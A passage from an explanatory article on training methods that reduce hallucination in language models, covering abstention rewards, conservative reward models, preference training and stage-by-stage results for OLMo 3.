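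Training can still miss the threshold. A common method has the model attempt each question several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, a group that contains only these does not reinforce abstaining. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward of this kind soon drove abstention almost to zero, whereas a penalty for wrong answers preserved it. But *KARL* (2026) reports that a fixed penalty can cause too much abstention. Early in training, many groups contain only errors and abstentions, so the abstentions score above average and are reinforced. The model can then get stuck abstaining on questions it could have learned to answer.

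*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) goes further by giving an expression of uncertainty the same full credit as a right answer. By the arithmetic above, answering would then never earn more than abstaining. In practice, Qwen3 8B abstained on 55 percent of the questions in PopQA, a trivia test, and its overall accuracy fell by less than a relative 15 percent. The paper's explanation is that the model could earn the reward with little change to its behavior by keeping the answers it was sure of. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found that a moderate reward for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of accuracy, particularly in larger models.

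Long answers are harder to score because checking every claim in every attempt against Wikipedia is slow and expensive. Kang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to estimate the score, which is 2 points for each true claim and −3 for each false one. This brings back the original problem, because the reward model has gaps in its knowledge too. If its training data contain many true claims it can't verify, it learns to give high scores to unfamiliar claims, including invented ones.

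To solve this, they trained a "conservative" reward model on text written by the same base model it was built from. Most of the claims in this text that were unfamiliar to the reward model had been made up, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Models trained with it stated far fewer false facts than models trained with a standard reward model, and about as many true ones. Compared with SFT models, they stated fewer false facts and at least as many true ones. When asked about the film *The Whales of August*, the SFT model placed it in an invented town, while the model trained with the conservative reward model wrote only that it is about two elderly sisters living together in Maine.

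Shorter answers may account for much of this benefit. Liu and colleagues note that the original model produced only 2.7 claims per answer. When they repeated the method with answers of about 21 claims, 33.2 percent of the claims were true, barely above the 32.7 percent for SFT.

Preference training can also make a model less accurate. When Lin and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to prefer biographies written with retrieved documents over ones written from its own memory, the share of true claims fell to 23.5 percent. The preferred text was more accurate, but the model could match it only by inventing similar details. With the 70B model, DPO for instruction following alone raised the number of false claims in an average biography from 26.8 to 35.0. Combining FLAME's SFT with preference pairs chosen for accuracy limited the number to 28.5 and also produced more true claims.

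The public checkpoints of OLMo 3 7B show how an ordinary recipe changes a model at each stage. Becker and colleagues put them through the same biography test:

| Stage | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 9 | 4,638 | 30.7% |
| DPO | 200 | 5,230 | 45.7% |
| RLVR | 229 | 4,860 | 51.8% |

After DPO, the model refused far more often but made more supported claims in total. The number of false claims fell from about 10,500 after SFT to 4,500 after RLVR. The later stages used different data as well as different objectives, so the table doesn't show which was responsible. On the WildHalu subjects, the supported share hardly changed, from 77.9 percent after SFT to 78.5 percent after RLVR. With SFT alone, Recall Rewrite reached 82.7 percent on those subjects but only 47.3 percent on biographies. It is not yet known whether its gains would survive later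 training or add to the gains from that training.

### Which method for which error

The right choice depends on whether the developer is more worried about lost answers or invented ones, and on whether the model needs to learn the new facts:

| Method | Explanation it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-probability filter | Guessing, in part | Less detailed answers, with no gain in refusals |
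| Recall Rewrite | Guessing and default responses | Many refusals, and new data for every base model |
| Early stopping or attention-only training | Interference | Few new facts learned |
| Self-distillation | Interference | A second model to run during training |
| Prereq-Tune | Guessing | An extra training stage and invented data |
| PRISM | Overconfidence in weakly supported claims | Annotated data, and weaker general skills if overused |
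| Rewards for abstaining | Guessing and default responses | A reliable way to check answers, and a risk of excessive abstention |

If the new facts don't matter, removing them should reduce both errors, because it leaves less to guess at and less to interfere with old facts. If they do matter, self-distillation followed by rewards for abstaining is a sensible combination to test. Becker and colleagues prefer to leave new facts to further pretraining, or to let the model look them up when it answers.

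Recall Rewrite and training with rewards loosely resemble the conditions that make children copy less. Recall Rewrite removes the unnecessary part of the demonstration, and rewards make the result the goal.

There is little public evidence of what developers used in 2025 and 2026. Besides the OLMo 3 recipe, there is NVIDIA's, which combines reinforcement learning with filters that select correct demonstrations but do not test what the model knows. Xu and colleagues work at Tencent, but they tested PRISM on Qwen and Llama models and do not present it as the recipe for a Tencent product. OpenAI's figures show that GPT-5-thinking-mini abstains much more than its predecessor, but not which part of its training caused the change.
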